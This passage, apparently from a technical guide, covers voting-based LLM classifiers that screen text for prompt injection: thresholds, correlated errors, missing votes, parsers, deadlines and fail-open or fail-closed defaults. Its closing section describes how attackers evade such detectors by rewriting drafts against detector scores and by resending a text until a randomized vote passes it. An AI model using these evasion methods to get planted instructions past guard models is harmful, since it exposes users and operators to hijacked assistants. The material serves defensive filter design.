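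Voting also helps less at the lower cost. With one call per text, the loss would be 2,980, and the best threshold reduces it to 2,595, not to 93.

The labelled set may be too small to separate neighbouring thresholds. When a missed harmful text counts as much as 50 false alarms, a threshold of one vote beats a threshold of two by 109, but that difference rests on 20 harmful and 90 harmless texts and has a standard error of about 240. With this weighting, the counts are good evidence against a threshold of four or five, but they are too few to rank thresholds of one, two and three. Adding harmful texts would help most, because each one carries so much weight.

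If the operator has only two calls per text, a formula can estimate the missing counts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicts the accuracy of repeated votes with a beta-binomial distribution, which needs only the average chance p of a correct vote and the error correlation ρ. It treats each text's own chance as a draw from a Beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. For the harmful texts above, p is 0.9 and ρ is 0.71, and the formula predicts about 95 misses at a threshold of three. The actual count was 90, while independent votes would have given 9. The method assumes that difficulty varies smoothly across texts, so the prediction could be well off if one family of attacks gets a flag on 30% of calls and everything else gets one nearly always.

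### Strict and lenient rules in practice

A study of city-council meetings shows the trade clearly, although it has nothing to do with hostile text. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash listen to recordings from five American cities and label 1,761 speakers as officials or members of the public. They ran the model in three ways that differed in the accompanying audio clips. Treating "public" as the flag, the main results were:

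| Rule | Precision | Share of public speakers found |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two versions agree (best precision) | 93.0% | 65.2% |
| Majority of three versions | 89.5% | 77.7% |
| Either of two versions (most speakers found) | 80.3% | 85.4% |

The top and bottom rows combine different pairs of versions. For the pair in the top row, accepting either vote instead of requiring both raised the share of public speakers found from 65.2% to 82.4% and lowered precision from 93.0% to 81.2%. It found 119 more public speakers and mislabelled 98 more officials, which is a reasonable exchange when 39% of speakers belong to the public. At the same rates, in a stream of 100,000 texts of which 1% are harmful, accepting either vote would catch 172 more harmful texts and raise roughly 9,100 more false alarms.

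The same figures imply that the two versions had false-alarm rates of about 6.4% and 9.2%. If those errors were independent, both versions would have wrongly flagged the same 0.6% of officials. They both wrongly flagged 3.2%, so the strict rule gave much less protection against false alarms than it would have if the errors were independent.

The closest evidence on planted instructions comes from *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested five detectors on text that web-browsing assistants might read. The best detector was PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction.

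| Rule | Attacks flagged (of 991) | False alarms (of 2,707) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor alone | 274 | 3 |
| Any of the five detectors | 305 | 46 |
| Majority of the five | 58 | 0 |

The majority vote missed most of the attacks that PromptArmor caught, because two of the five detectors flagged none and the other three all had to agree. An operator who assumed five equal and independent votes would have required three and lost most of the detections. Flagging a text on one vote is not clearly better than using PromptArmor alone. At a prevalence of 1%, it is better only if a missed attack does more harm than about 50 false alarms, and that estimate depends on just three false alarms by PromptArmor.

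The same experiment shows how a filter can end up with a one-vote rule unintentionally. The test's comments and issue reports came from 120 web pages with an average of 6.7 segments each. If a flag on any segment blocks the page, a false-alarm rate of 2.48% per segment becomes about 15.5% per page, assuming false alarms are independent.

Adding classifiers that rarely flag anything to a panel makes a majority harder to reach. Salman and colleagues trained seven spam classifiers of different designs and tested them on unaltered spam. Requiring two votes from the best three classifiers caught 99.2% of the spam, three from the best five caught 95.9%, and four from all seven caught 89.0%. Requiring only one vote caught 99.7% at every panel size, but it also raised more false alarms, which these detection rates don't include.

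Lowering the threshold helps little when very few models vote to flag a text. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes 14 language models that checked whether other models' outputs were valid. A simple majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid outputs. Letting a small minority veto an output raised that to 30.9%, while 95.5% of valid outputs were still accepted. Most invalid outputs were still missed because too few models voted against them.

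A strict rule can also leave too many false alarms. In *Pramana* (2026), three Claude models of different sizes checked claims for a network of software agents. Requiring a majority gave a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 27%, while requiring unanimity gave 88% and 10%. At a prevalence of 1%, a majority would be the better choice only if a miss did more harm than 168 false alarms. Even unanimity would raise 9,900 false alarms in 100,000 texts. These models would need a better prompt before the choice of threshold mattered much.

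### Choosing the number of calls and the threshold together

So far the number of votes has been fixed. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, choose the number of votes and the threshold together. Their system checks a model's own outputs. A generator writes a draft, n copies of a checking model vote on it, and the system releases the draft if at least k approve. Otherwise the generator writes a new one.

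Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, c the cost of one check relative to writing one draft, and P_bad and P_good the chances that a bad or a good draft collects enough approvals. Then

failure rate = b·P_bad / [b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good]

cost per accepted draft = (1 + nc) / [b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good].

The first formula gives the share of accepted drafts that are bad. The second divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A program computes both for every pair of n and k, discards the pairs that exceed the target failure rate, and picks the cheapest of the rest.

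Watts and Sokol estimate the approval chances in two ways. The pooled estimate uses one average approval rate for all bad drafts and another for all good ones. The other estimate gives each sampled draft its own approval rate, so it allows for bad drafts that the checkers approve unusually often. They tested both estimates with six checkers on a mathematics problem in which a user insists on a wrong answer (using GPT-4o-mini) and on a customer-service bot that an attacker asks for a password (using GPT-3.5).

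| Task | Failures with no checkers | Pooled prediction | Per-draft prediction | Observed failures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% (13.4–17.8%) |
| Password | 22% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% (2.3–4.5%) |

The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formula produces the pooled predictions only with a threshold of three. With four, the formula gives 3.7% and 0.35%. The mismatch may arise because stopping a draft on four rejections is the same as accepting it on three approvals. An operator who copies the method should decide whether the program counts approvals or rejections.

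Both estimates were close at six checkers, although the pooled one fell just below the observed interval for the password task. They diverge as the target gets stricter. For a failure rate of one in a trillion on that task, the estimated cost is 41 times that of an unchecked draft using the pooled estimate and 160 times using the per-draft estimate. Neither figure is very reliable, since the sample contained only 11 drafts that revealed the password. The prediction would fail if there were even one unseen kind of bad draft that the checkers rate highly, and the proof that failures can become arbitrarily rare assumes that the highest-rated draft is safe.

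The same search works for a mail filter, but a filter can't get a replacement e-mail, so each harmless text it stops is a false alarm and not just a reason to generate another draft. Suppose the operator wants a detection rate of at least 99% and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%, using the independent votes from the first table. One to three calls can't meet both targets, but four calls with two flags needed give a detection rate of 99.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.23%. If the limit on false alarms is 0.1%, the smallest number of calls that works is five, with three flags needed. With real votes, the operator would run the same search on the labelled counts and might find no solution. The invented classifier above, for example, misses 5.5% of attacks even at the most lenient threshold.

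### Ties and extra labels

With an even number of votes, "majority" doesn't define how to treat a tie, and the software may settle it in a way nobody intended. Stating k, the number of votes needed to flag a text, removes the problem. With four votes, a text that gets a 2–2 split is flagged if k = 2 and passes if k = 3.

The earlier test for a group of texts also applies to tied votes. With four independent votes at the usual rates, about 49 harmful and 228 harmless texts in the stream split evenly. Flagging them all is better than passing them all if a miss is more than 4.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A coin toss can't beat the better of these two options, because its expected loss is the average of theirs.

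Ties are common between two judges. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked answers about office documents. Gemini and Claude disagreed on 22.1% of the points they checked, so when those two voted first, GPT-5.4 decided the verdict on those points. A panel of two with a third model on call is cheap to run, but the third model decides every disputed text.

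With three or more labels, even an odd number of votes can produce no majority. Suppose five votes are two "harmful", two "suspicious" and one "harmless". Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, accept a label only if it has at least k votes and more than any other, and otherwise report no consensus. Their rule would report no consensus for this text, even though four of the five votes were "harmful" or "suspicious". When the labels form a scale, an operator can first count every vote above "harmless" to decide whether to hold the text, then use the distinction between "harmful" and "suspicious" to decide what to do with it.

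A label for doubtful cases also needs its own voting threshold. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies fact-checking of claims with conflicting evidence. When three judges had no label for conflicting evidence, their majority wrongly picked a side on 88.7% of these claims. With the label available, a majority vote did so on 18.7%, and a rule that marked a claim as conflicting if any judge did so reduced this to 10.0%. The any-judge rule also leaves fewer claims with a definite answer.

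### Sending split votes to a stronger judge

Some classifiers can't meet an operator's needs at any threshold. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, including a language-model judge, on a deliberately difficult mixture of attacks and harmless texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks, too few for any of them to block text alone. One response is to use the votes to decide only the clear cases and send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

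The share of texts this sends on is one minus the chance of a unanimous vote in either direction. With five independent votes at the usual rates, 410 harmful and 9,512 harmless texts in the stream of 100,000 get a split vote, so nearly 10% of texts need a second review. The unanimous votes contain almost no errors.

In the observed counts, by contrast, only 110 harmful and 2,178 harmless texts have split votes, or 2.3% of the stream. A person would need about 38 hours to review them at a minute each. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 55 missed attacks and 1,049 false alarms, because all five votes agreed on those texts and the reviewer would never see them.

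Whether split votes are worth reviewing depends on how burdensome a review is. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, reviewing the split votes without error cuts the loss from 5,977 to 3,799, which is worthwhile if one review is less than 0.95 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the limit is 0.44. A reviewer who gets one text in ten wrong adds 11 misses and 218 false alarms, which lowers both limits.

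Texts with five flags may be more worth reviewing than those with split votes, since more than half of the 1,884 are harmless. Also reviewing these texts would remove the remaining false alarms, an average of 0.56 per review, assuming a perfect reviewer. Reviewing unanimous passes would be far less productive because only one in 1,742 is an attack. A random check of 1,000 would have only about a 40% chance of finding any attacks.

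How many errors escape review in this way depends on the model. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each four-option exam question ten times and counted an answer as sure if at least nine replies agreed. If a system sent every other question to a reviewer, their results would divide up as follows, with all figures as shares of the whole exam:

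| Model | Temperature | Questions sent on | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers never sent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.7 | 38% | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 13% | 7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7 | 4% | 2% | 17% |

The questions that the small model answered inconsistently included two thirds of its errors, but reviewing them would have meant reviewing more than a third of the exam. The same check on the 70-billion-parameter Llama would have sent few questions for review and missed nearly nine tenths of its errors, because it answered those consistently. These models are from 2024 and gave the letter of their answer before any explanation, so inconsistency may be a better sign of error in a classifier that reasons first.

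Panels of different models can also be wrong when the vote is clear, and this can be more common for one kind of error. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven models voted on whether programs were correct. The panel rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close and 7.5% when it was clear, so reviewing close votes would catch many of these errors. It accepted 53.6% of faulty programs when the vote was close and 39.1% when it was clear. A close vote was therefore a weak sign of this second error, which corresponds to missing an attack.

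Using a stronger model as the reviewer costs less than using a person, but the model may share the panel's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that highly accurate frontier models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. An operator can check for this by measuring the reviewing model's accuracy on the labelled texts with split votes. This is the accuracy that matters, and it will probably be lower than the model's accuracy on the whole test set.

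## Handling timeouts, output limits and missing votes

The voting rules so far assume that every call returns a verdict. In a live filter, some calls return none, and the program still has to decide whether to deliver or withhold the text. In the example below, one way of counting missing votes cuts detection by 13 points, and another raises false alarms about 900-fold.

### How votes go missing

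A call can fail to produce a valid vote in five ways:

- The deadline passes before the answer arrives.
- The output reaches its limit before the model writes a verdict.
- The output is complete, but the parser finds no permitted label in it, or finds two.
- The model declines to handle the text, or the provider's own safety filter rejects the request.
- The service returns an error, for example because it is overloaded.

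Only service errors are likely to affect all texts equally. Long texts take longer to process and may not fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four Gemma 4 models on 16,318 conversations with a context window of 4,096 tokens. About 50 conversations exceeded the window, and all four models returned empty responses to them. Odd texts, such as those that mix languages or encodings, can lead to longer reasoning, which may exceed the deadline or the output limit. Offensive or dangerous texts are more likely to trigger a refusal. Harmful texts are often long, odd or offensive, so a filter tends to lose more votes on them than on harmless texts.

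### Three ways to count a missing vote

Suppose a filter makes five independent calls and needs three flags. Each call has a 20% chance of failing at random, and each completed call has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

If the program counts a missing vote as "pass", the chance that a call on a harmful text counts as a flag falls from 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it counts a missing vote as "flag", the chance that a call on a harmless text counts as a flag rises from 0.02 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216. Under a third policy, the program ignores missing votes and flags the text if more than half of the valid votes are "flag". The last two columns show the results of each policy on the usual stream of 100,000 texts with 1% harmful.

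| Policy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No votes missing | 99.1% | 0.008% | 9 | 8 |
| Missing counts as "pass" | 86.2% | 0.004% | 138 | 4 |
| Missing counts as "flag" | 99.5% | 7.1% | 5 | 7,024 |
| Majority of the valid votes | 95.9% | 0.043% | 41 | 43 |

The third policy avoids both extremes, but it relies on very few votes for some texts. Texts with only one valid vote make up 0.64% of the total but cause 30% of the false alarms, because one mistaken call is enough to flag them. The remedy is to require a quorum, a minimum number of valid votes, before any decision counts.

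Some published protocols do not require a minimum number of valid votes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used three open models as judges to label whether chatbots had refused or complied with requests. If only one judge returned a valid vote, that vote became the majority verdict, and the largest judge settled any tie. These rules left fewer than 0.01% of responses unlabeled. However, all three judges agreed on only 22.4% of responses, and replacing the panel with a single judge sometimes reversed the paper's conclusion about whether a model had become safer. A label based on one valid vote is therefore weaker evidence than a label from the full panel, and a dataset that records only the final labels does not show which are which.

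In the five-call example, a quorum of three leaves 5.8% of texts undecided. Of the 1,000 attacks, the filter flags 912, passes 30 and leaves 58 undecided. Of the harmless texts, it flags 28 and leaves 5,734 undecided. The quorum prevents decisions based on one or two votes, but the operator still needs a rule for the undecided texts.

The flagging threshold also has to suit the number of valid votes. With four valid votes, the majority rule passes a text that gets two flags and two passes. If the filter flagged those ties instead, and used no quorum, its overall detection rate would rise from 95.9% to 97.9% and its false-alarm rate from 0.043% to 0.14%. The operator should therefore choose separate thresholds for three, four and five valid votes, using the same comparison of harms as before.

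Many missing votes don't affect the result, because three matching verdicts already settle it. In the example, about 67% of texts lack at least one vote, but the result is undecided for only 7.2%. The program can repeat the missing calls for only those undecided texts. If failures are random and the repeated calls eventually succeed, the filter returns to the 99.1% detection rate and 0.008% false-alarm rate of a full vote.

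### When harmful texts lose more votes

The result is much worse if failures are concentrated on harmful texts. Suppose calls fail 40% of the time on harmful texts and 5% of the time on harmless ones. If 1% of texts are harmful, the overall failure rate is only 5.35%. Counting failures as "pass" would give a detection rate of 97.4% if they were random, but the real rate would be 57.5%, because a call on a harmful text produces a flag only 54% of the time.

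The overall failure rate would not reveal this problem, so the operator should measure failure rates separately on texts labelled harmful and texts labelled harmless. If the rates differ, a missing vote is evidence about whether the text is harmful. In this example, a call is eight times as likely to fail on a harmful text as on a harmless one, so a failure multiplies the odds of harm by eight. If 1% of texts are harmful, one failure raises the chance that a text is harmful to about 7.5%. Five failures on one text usually have the same cause, so they don't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

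### Setting the output limit

The output limit is the maximum number of tokens a call may generate. Many providers count reasoning towards it, so a model can reach the limit before it writes a verdict. This happened to some models under a ten-token limit in the tests by Laddha and colleagues, and it probably explains why roughly 24% of one judge's verdicts were missing in Ayyagari's pilot run.

Reasoning under too tight a token limit can be worse than not reasoning. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens four models normally used on mathematics problems, then allowed them only a fraction of that number. They compared the results with those from prompts that asked for an answer without reasoning.

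| Model | Share of usual tokens allowed | Correct with limited reasoning | Correct with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 17% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 7% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 17% | 53% |

Grok 4.1 was much less sensitive and still solved 83% of the problems with a tenth of its usual tokens. The reported scores are all close to multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each test had about 30 problems. The gaps in the table are too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the paper could be.

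Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain of reasoning leads the model to a wrong answer. Their scoring also counts missing answers as failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from wrong answers and how much from missing ones. The difference matters for a filter, which can repeat a call that returned no verdict but will count a wrong verdict as a valid vote. An operator who can't run full reasoning should test the model with reasoning switched off before trying to cut the reasoning short.

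Where the verdict comes in the output also matters, because a limit that cuts off only a later explanation loses no votes. Garg and Sagtani switched reasoning off and set limits of 256 tokens for general-knowledge questions and 512 for medical ones. These limits cut off 65% and 57% of the answers, respectively. On the general-knowledge questions, however, the parser failed to find an answer letter in only 5.4% to 12.4% of outputs, depending on the model, so most of the shortened outputs had already named an answer. If a classifier reasons first, the limit must leave room for the reasoning and the verdict.

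To choose an output limit, the operator can run the labelled texts with a very high limit and record how many tokens each call uses up to the end of its verdict. The final limit should be above nearly all of these token counts. For example, if 95% of calls finish within 900 tokens and 99% within 2,400, a limit of 1,000 would lose nearly 5% of votes and a limit of 2,500 would lose less than 1%. The operator should check the token counts for harmful texts separately, because these texts are a small part of most samples of real traffic and may take more tokens.

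Garg and Sagtani recommend limits that cut off fewer than 5% of outputs. In the five-call example, losing 5% of votes at random and counting them as "pass" lowers the detection rate from 99.1% to 97.6%, while losing 1% lowers it only to 98.9%. A 1% target seems worthwhile, since raising the limit doesn't change the price of calls that already finish within the lower one. If none of 300 different harmful texts hits the limit, the true cutoff rate on similar texts is probably below 1%.

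Even a very high output limit may not be enough. In their study of contracts, Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, but 17 responses across their tests used all of those tokens without giving a final answer.

### Counting failed calls in a test

Zhang and colleagues counted those 17 responses as wrong. In the main test of the smaller Qwen model, six of 123 responses failed, each of which should have contained 17 labels. The model's accuracy depends on how the test treats them:

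| Treatment of failed responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 74.2% |
| Leave them out | 78.0% |
| Assume every missing label would have been right | 79.1% |

Garg and Sagtani instead left out answers that their parser could not read. Their smallest model scored 53.2% on the general-knowledge questions, but it gave a readable answer to only 87.6% of them. Counting the rest as wrong would lower its score to 46.6%. The largest model's score would fall less, from 82.1% to 77.7%, because more of its answers were readable.

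A missing verdict is a missed attack if the filter lets malicious text through and a false alarm if it blocks harmless text. The test should therefore treat every failed call as the live filter would, and report the resulting detection and false-alarm rates along with the number of failures of each kind. The operator also needs to keep the raw output and any error message. Zhang and colleagues recorded too little about one failed request to Gemini 3.1 Pro to show whether the connection or the decoding of the response had failed.

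### Reading the verdict

A parser can also turn a clear verdict into the wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether a small model had answered trivia questions correctly. Their first run recorded 190 verdicts of CORRECT and none of INCORRECT. The parser searched for CORRECT first, which also appears inside INCORRECT, so it counted every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They fixed the error by matching whole words and checking for INCORRECT first.

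The same mistake is easy to make with "safe" and "unsafe". A related error is to search the entire output for a label. If the analysis says that a text "is not an injection, although it resembles one", a search for "injection" would count this as a flag. The parser should check only the place reserved for the verdict and accept only an exact match.

Aamir and Bin Adil found their error because it was implausible that such a small model would give no wrong answers. An operator can make the same check by counting "flag", "pass" and missing verdicts each day and investigating any label that disappears or suddenly becomes common. Because the researchers had stored the models' answers, they could regrade them all without generating new ones. An operator who stores the filter's raw outputs can likewise correct a parser and recalculate past votes.

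Fixed output schemas prevent many format errors. The operator specifies the fields of a record and a short list of permitted labels. At each position, the decoder gives zero probability to every token that would break this format and rescales the other probabilities. The verdict field can then contain only "flag" or "pass".

Constraining the output to a schema guarantees a readable label, but the label may not be meaningful. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of beginning a refusal, 0.1 of writing "flag" and 0.3 of writing "pass". If the schema allows only the two labels, rescaling turns these into 0.25 for "flag" and 0.75 for "pass". The program then usually receives what looks like an ordinary "pass" instead of a refusal. A third label such as "cannot judge" gives the model a way to report the problem, and the program can count it as a missing vote. The schema should still put any reasoning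 field before the verdict. An output limit can also cut off the record despite the schema.

Without a strict schema, the share of well-formed outputs varies widely between models. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested a filter that checks developers' requests to coding assistants for passwords, personal data, confidential information and injected instructions. They ran 927 requests through four models and asked for a JSON record each time. Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 always returned valid JSON. The study's main model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, returned it 89.9% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 84.5%.

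PolicyGuard is designed to block a request when the response is not valid JSON. In the test, however, a second parser extracted decisions from the main model's 93 malformed responses. The reported false-alarm rate of 3.0% therefore depends on that parser. If malformed responses were equally common for harmless and sensitive requests, blocking them all would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 13%. An operator should test the parser the live system will use.

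### Choosing a deadline

A deadline limits how long a reader waits, but it also turns slow calls into missing votes. Small trained classifiers rarely have this problem. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) describe language-model evaluators as typically 5 to 10 times slower than classifiers. The figure comes from their summary of related work, and they work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails.

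Reasoning can widen the gap much further. Zhang and colleagues timed requests that each asked for 17 labels about one contract:

| System | Reasoning setting | Median time | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | none | 1.2 s | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | minimal | 1.6 s | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | none | 1.7 s | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | adaptive, medium effort | 3.3 s | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | medium | 11.6 s | 82.6% |
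| GPT-6 Astra | high | 20.9 s | 81.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, on one processor | on | 134.6 s | 79.2% |

The slowest systems were not the most accurate on this task, although longer reasoning might help on harder material. A filter that needs only one label would be faster. Gemini 3.5 Flash's median time fell from 1.86 to 0.99 seconds when it gave one label instead of 17 for the same material. Much of the Qwen model's delay comes from reasoning, since it averaged about 3 seconds on similar requests with reasoning off.

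PolicyGuard allows ten seconds for a response. In the test, half of its main model's responses arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, but the same deadline would have lost more than half of the responses from Terra and Astra on the contract task. The operator should base the deadline on measurements, as with the output limit, and check that the two settings are compatible. A model that generates 100 tokens per second can write only about 1,000 in ten seconds, so it would never reach an output limit of 4,000.

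Parallel votes make slow calls more noticeable. If each of five calls has a 5% chance of taking longer than 2.4 seconds, there is only a 77% chance that all five finish by then, but a 99.9% chance that at least three do. A classifier could therefore decide on the first three votes and cancel the remaining calls.

The first votes to arrive may not be typical, however. Suppose a model flags a certain attack in 60% of calls, after a careful analysis, and passes it in the other 40%, after a quick one. A majority of all five votes flags the attack 68% of the time. If every "pass" arrives before any "flag", a majority of the first three votes flags it only 34% of the time. The bias could also improve accuracy, for instance if the model reasons longest when it is confused. The operator can measure the effect by comparing the first three votes with three randomly chosen votes on each labelled text.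 The earlier rule of stopping once a label has enough votes avoids this bias but saves less time.

A deadline also means that plain messages will usually get a full set of votes, while long or confusing ones lose some of theirs. The average error rate may hardly change, but more of the errors will fall on the texts that take longest to judge.

### When to retry

Retries work well when failures are random. In the five-call example, retrying each failed call once cuts the share of missing votes from 20% to 4%. With a quorum of three, this reduces the share of undecided texts from 5.8% to 0.06%.

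The program can retry a slow call before the full deadline. If 95% of calls finish within 2.4 seconds, it can send a second copy of any call that takes longer and use whichever valid answer arrives first. If the delays were independent, about 0.25% of calls would still lack an answer after 4.8 seconds. But if the text causes the delay, both copies will probably be slow.

The right way to retry depends on why the verdict is missing. After a service error, the program should wait briefly and send the same request again, with a limit on the number of attempts so that retries don't overload the service. If a greedy call ran out of tokens, repeating it unchanged will probably use up the limit again, so the retry needs a higher limit or less reasoning. If the model refuses a text, a prompt that explains the classification task more clearly may help, or the program can send the text to another model.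 A text that is too long needs a larger context window, or the program has to classify it in parts, and each extra part adds another chance of a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues treat any system with retries as a separate configuration with its own accuracy and cost. This is a good rule for filters too, because retrying a sampled call until it finishes within the limit selects for short reasoning, and switching to another model changes both error rates. The labelled test should include every retry and fallback that the live filter uses.

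### Fail-open and fail-closed

When retries run out, the filter needs a default. A fail-open filter lets the text through, and a fail-closed filter blocks it.

PolicyGuard fails closed after a timeout, a service error, an unreadable response or an unknown label. Park and colleagues justify this by arguing that a password can't be recalled once it reaches an outside model, whereas a blocked developer is only inconvenienced. The developer also sees the block and can try again. The case for blocking is weaker for incoming mail, because neither the sender nor the recipient may know that a message is missing.

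By the earlier comparison of harms, blocking undecided texts is better than passing them if a miss is more than (1 − h) / h times as bad as a false alarm, where h is the share of undecided texts that are harmful. If 1% of all texts are harmful and failures are random, h is also 1% and the threshold is 99. With the same 1%, a filter that makes one call per text and fails on 40% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones has an h of about 7.5%, which lowers the threshold to about 12. The operator in the second case has a much stronger reason to block undecided texts, though the filter and the stream may otherwise be the same.

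A single failed text and a service outage may need different defaults. If the 100,000 texts in the stream arrive evenly over a day, about 4,170 arrive during a one-hour outage. A fail-open filter would let through about 42 attacks, and a fail-closed filter would block about 4,125 harmless texts. Holding the texts in a queue until the service returns avoids both errors but delays the texts. If the delay is unacceptable, a small classifier on the operator's own server can classify them during the outage, provided its error rates are known.

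Attackers can exploit both defaults, because hostile text can prolong a guard model's reasoning. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that under a hard token limit, a fail-open guard may then let an attack through, while a fail-closed one denies service to legitimate users. A mail program can reduce the second harm by delivering an e-mail without a verdict to the inbox as usual but keeping it from the assistant, with a note that the summary leaves out one message. The user can still read the message, and any instructions hidden in it can't reach the assistant's tools.

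## When the text is written to mislead the classifier

Detection rates are measured on attacks collected before the test. An attacker can outperform the average attack in that collection by rewriting a text until the classifier passes it. The operator therefore needs to know how hard it is to find such a text and how often it passes once found.

### Searching for a text that passes

Suppose a classifier always flags 90% of an author's possible drafts and never flags the other 10%. An author who tries drafts at random needs ten on average to find one that passes. Against a majority vote of three such models with independent errors, only 2.8% of drafts pass, so the author needs about 36. With the error correlation of ρ = 0.6 used earlier, 7.3% pass and the author needs about 14. Voting makes the search longer, but a draft that succeeds will pass every time the author sends it. Real authors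 learn from rejections, so they would probably need fewer drafts.

Searching for a text that misleads the classifier makes the voters' errors more correlated, because all the voters read the same text and the author keeps only drafts that mislead enough of them at once. An error correlation measured on ordinary attacks is therefore too low for texts found this way.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, searched for texts of this kind against 12 published defences, four of which were separate detectors. Their program proposed a planted instruction, read the detector's score and verdict, and used a language model to suggest changes. More than 90% of its attacks succeeded against PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector, and 71% against PIGuard. Human contestants found hundreds of other successful attacks. Many of the successful texts looked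 like routine office notes, so a detector could not flag them without raising many more false alarms on harmless text. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks, but Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Keeping the design secret offers limited protection. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this procedure and 95% of the time with it.

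### Sending the same text again

If verdicts vary, an author doesn't even have to rewrite the text. When each attempt passes independently with probability p, at least one of N attempts passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance of passing per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | above 99.9% |
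| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Repeated attempts can defeat even a good vote. The majority of five independent votes described earlier catches 99.1% of attacks, but if the filter judges each copy afresh, there is a 58% chance that at least one of 100 copies gets through. To keep that chance below 5%, the vote could miss only about one copy in 2,000. The attacker may not need to retry deliberately, because a single mailing to 100 people amounts to 100 attempts.

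In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "nag factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by resubmitting the same input to a randomized classifier. They studied image classifiers that add random noise to many copies of a picture and take the majority label. As the attacker resubmitted the pictures, the share that the classifier labelled correctly every time fell if it used fresh noise for each request, but stayed level if it reused the same noise. The difference remained when each vote used 100 noisy copies.

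Using the same noise every time usually reduced protection only slightly against attackers who designed their pictures with full knowledge of the defence. In one of the three defences tested, however, accuracy on attacked pictures was 67% with a single fixed noise pattern, compared with 88% with fresh noise. Rotating among three fixed patterns removed this difference.

Fixed verdicts have a different weakness, which is that all copies of a text get the same verdict, so an author who can test drafts beforehand will choose one that passes and every copy will get through. If verdicts are random and each call has a 90% chance of flagging the text, only about 100 of 1,000 copies pass. Random verdicts thus limit the damage from a mass mailing, but fixed ones are better when a single success is enough to cause serious harm and the author can't test in advance.

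### Stored verdicts and limits on attempts

An operator can make a sampled vote give identical texts the same decision by storing the first decision with a fingerprint of the text, a short code computed from its exact characters. The program reuses that decision whenever the same text arrives. If the vote passes an attack 1% of the time, this lowers the chance that at least one of 100 identical copies gets through from 63% to 1%. If a recipient later reports the text, the operator can change the stored decision to block further copies and can trace those already delivered. The program should discard stored decisions when the model or policy changes and never store a missing verdict as a "pass".

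The operator should store both pass and flag verdicts. If it stored only flags and judged passed texts again each time, a harmless newsletter with a 2% chance of a flag per judgment would have an 87% chance of at least one flag over 100 deliveries, and that flag would block every later copy.

Changing one character gives a text a new fingerprint. The program can remove invisible characters and recipients' names before computing the fingerprint, but an author can still change it by rewording a sentence. Matching similar texts would catch more variants, but it could also give the stored "pass" of a harmless text to a version with a newly planted instruction. Similar texts should therefore share a limit on attempts rather than a verdict.

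If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a limit of five attempts keeps the author's overall chance below 5%. An author can easily evade a per-sender limit by using extra addresses, which is another reason to count similar texts together. The author may also be able to test drafts on their own account, so the service should not reveal scores, which Nasr and colleagues used to guide their search. The case for stored verdicts and attempt limits rests on this arithmetic and the image experiments, not on measurements from live mail filters.

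### Features that sway safety judges

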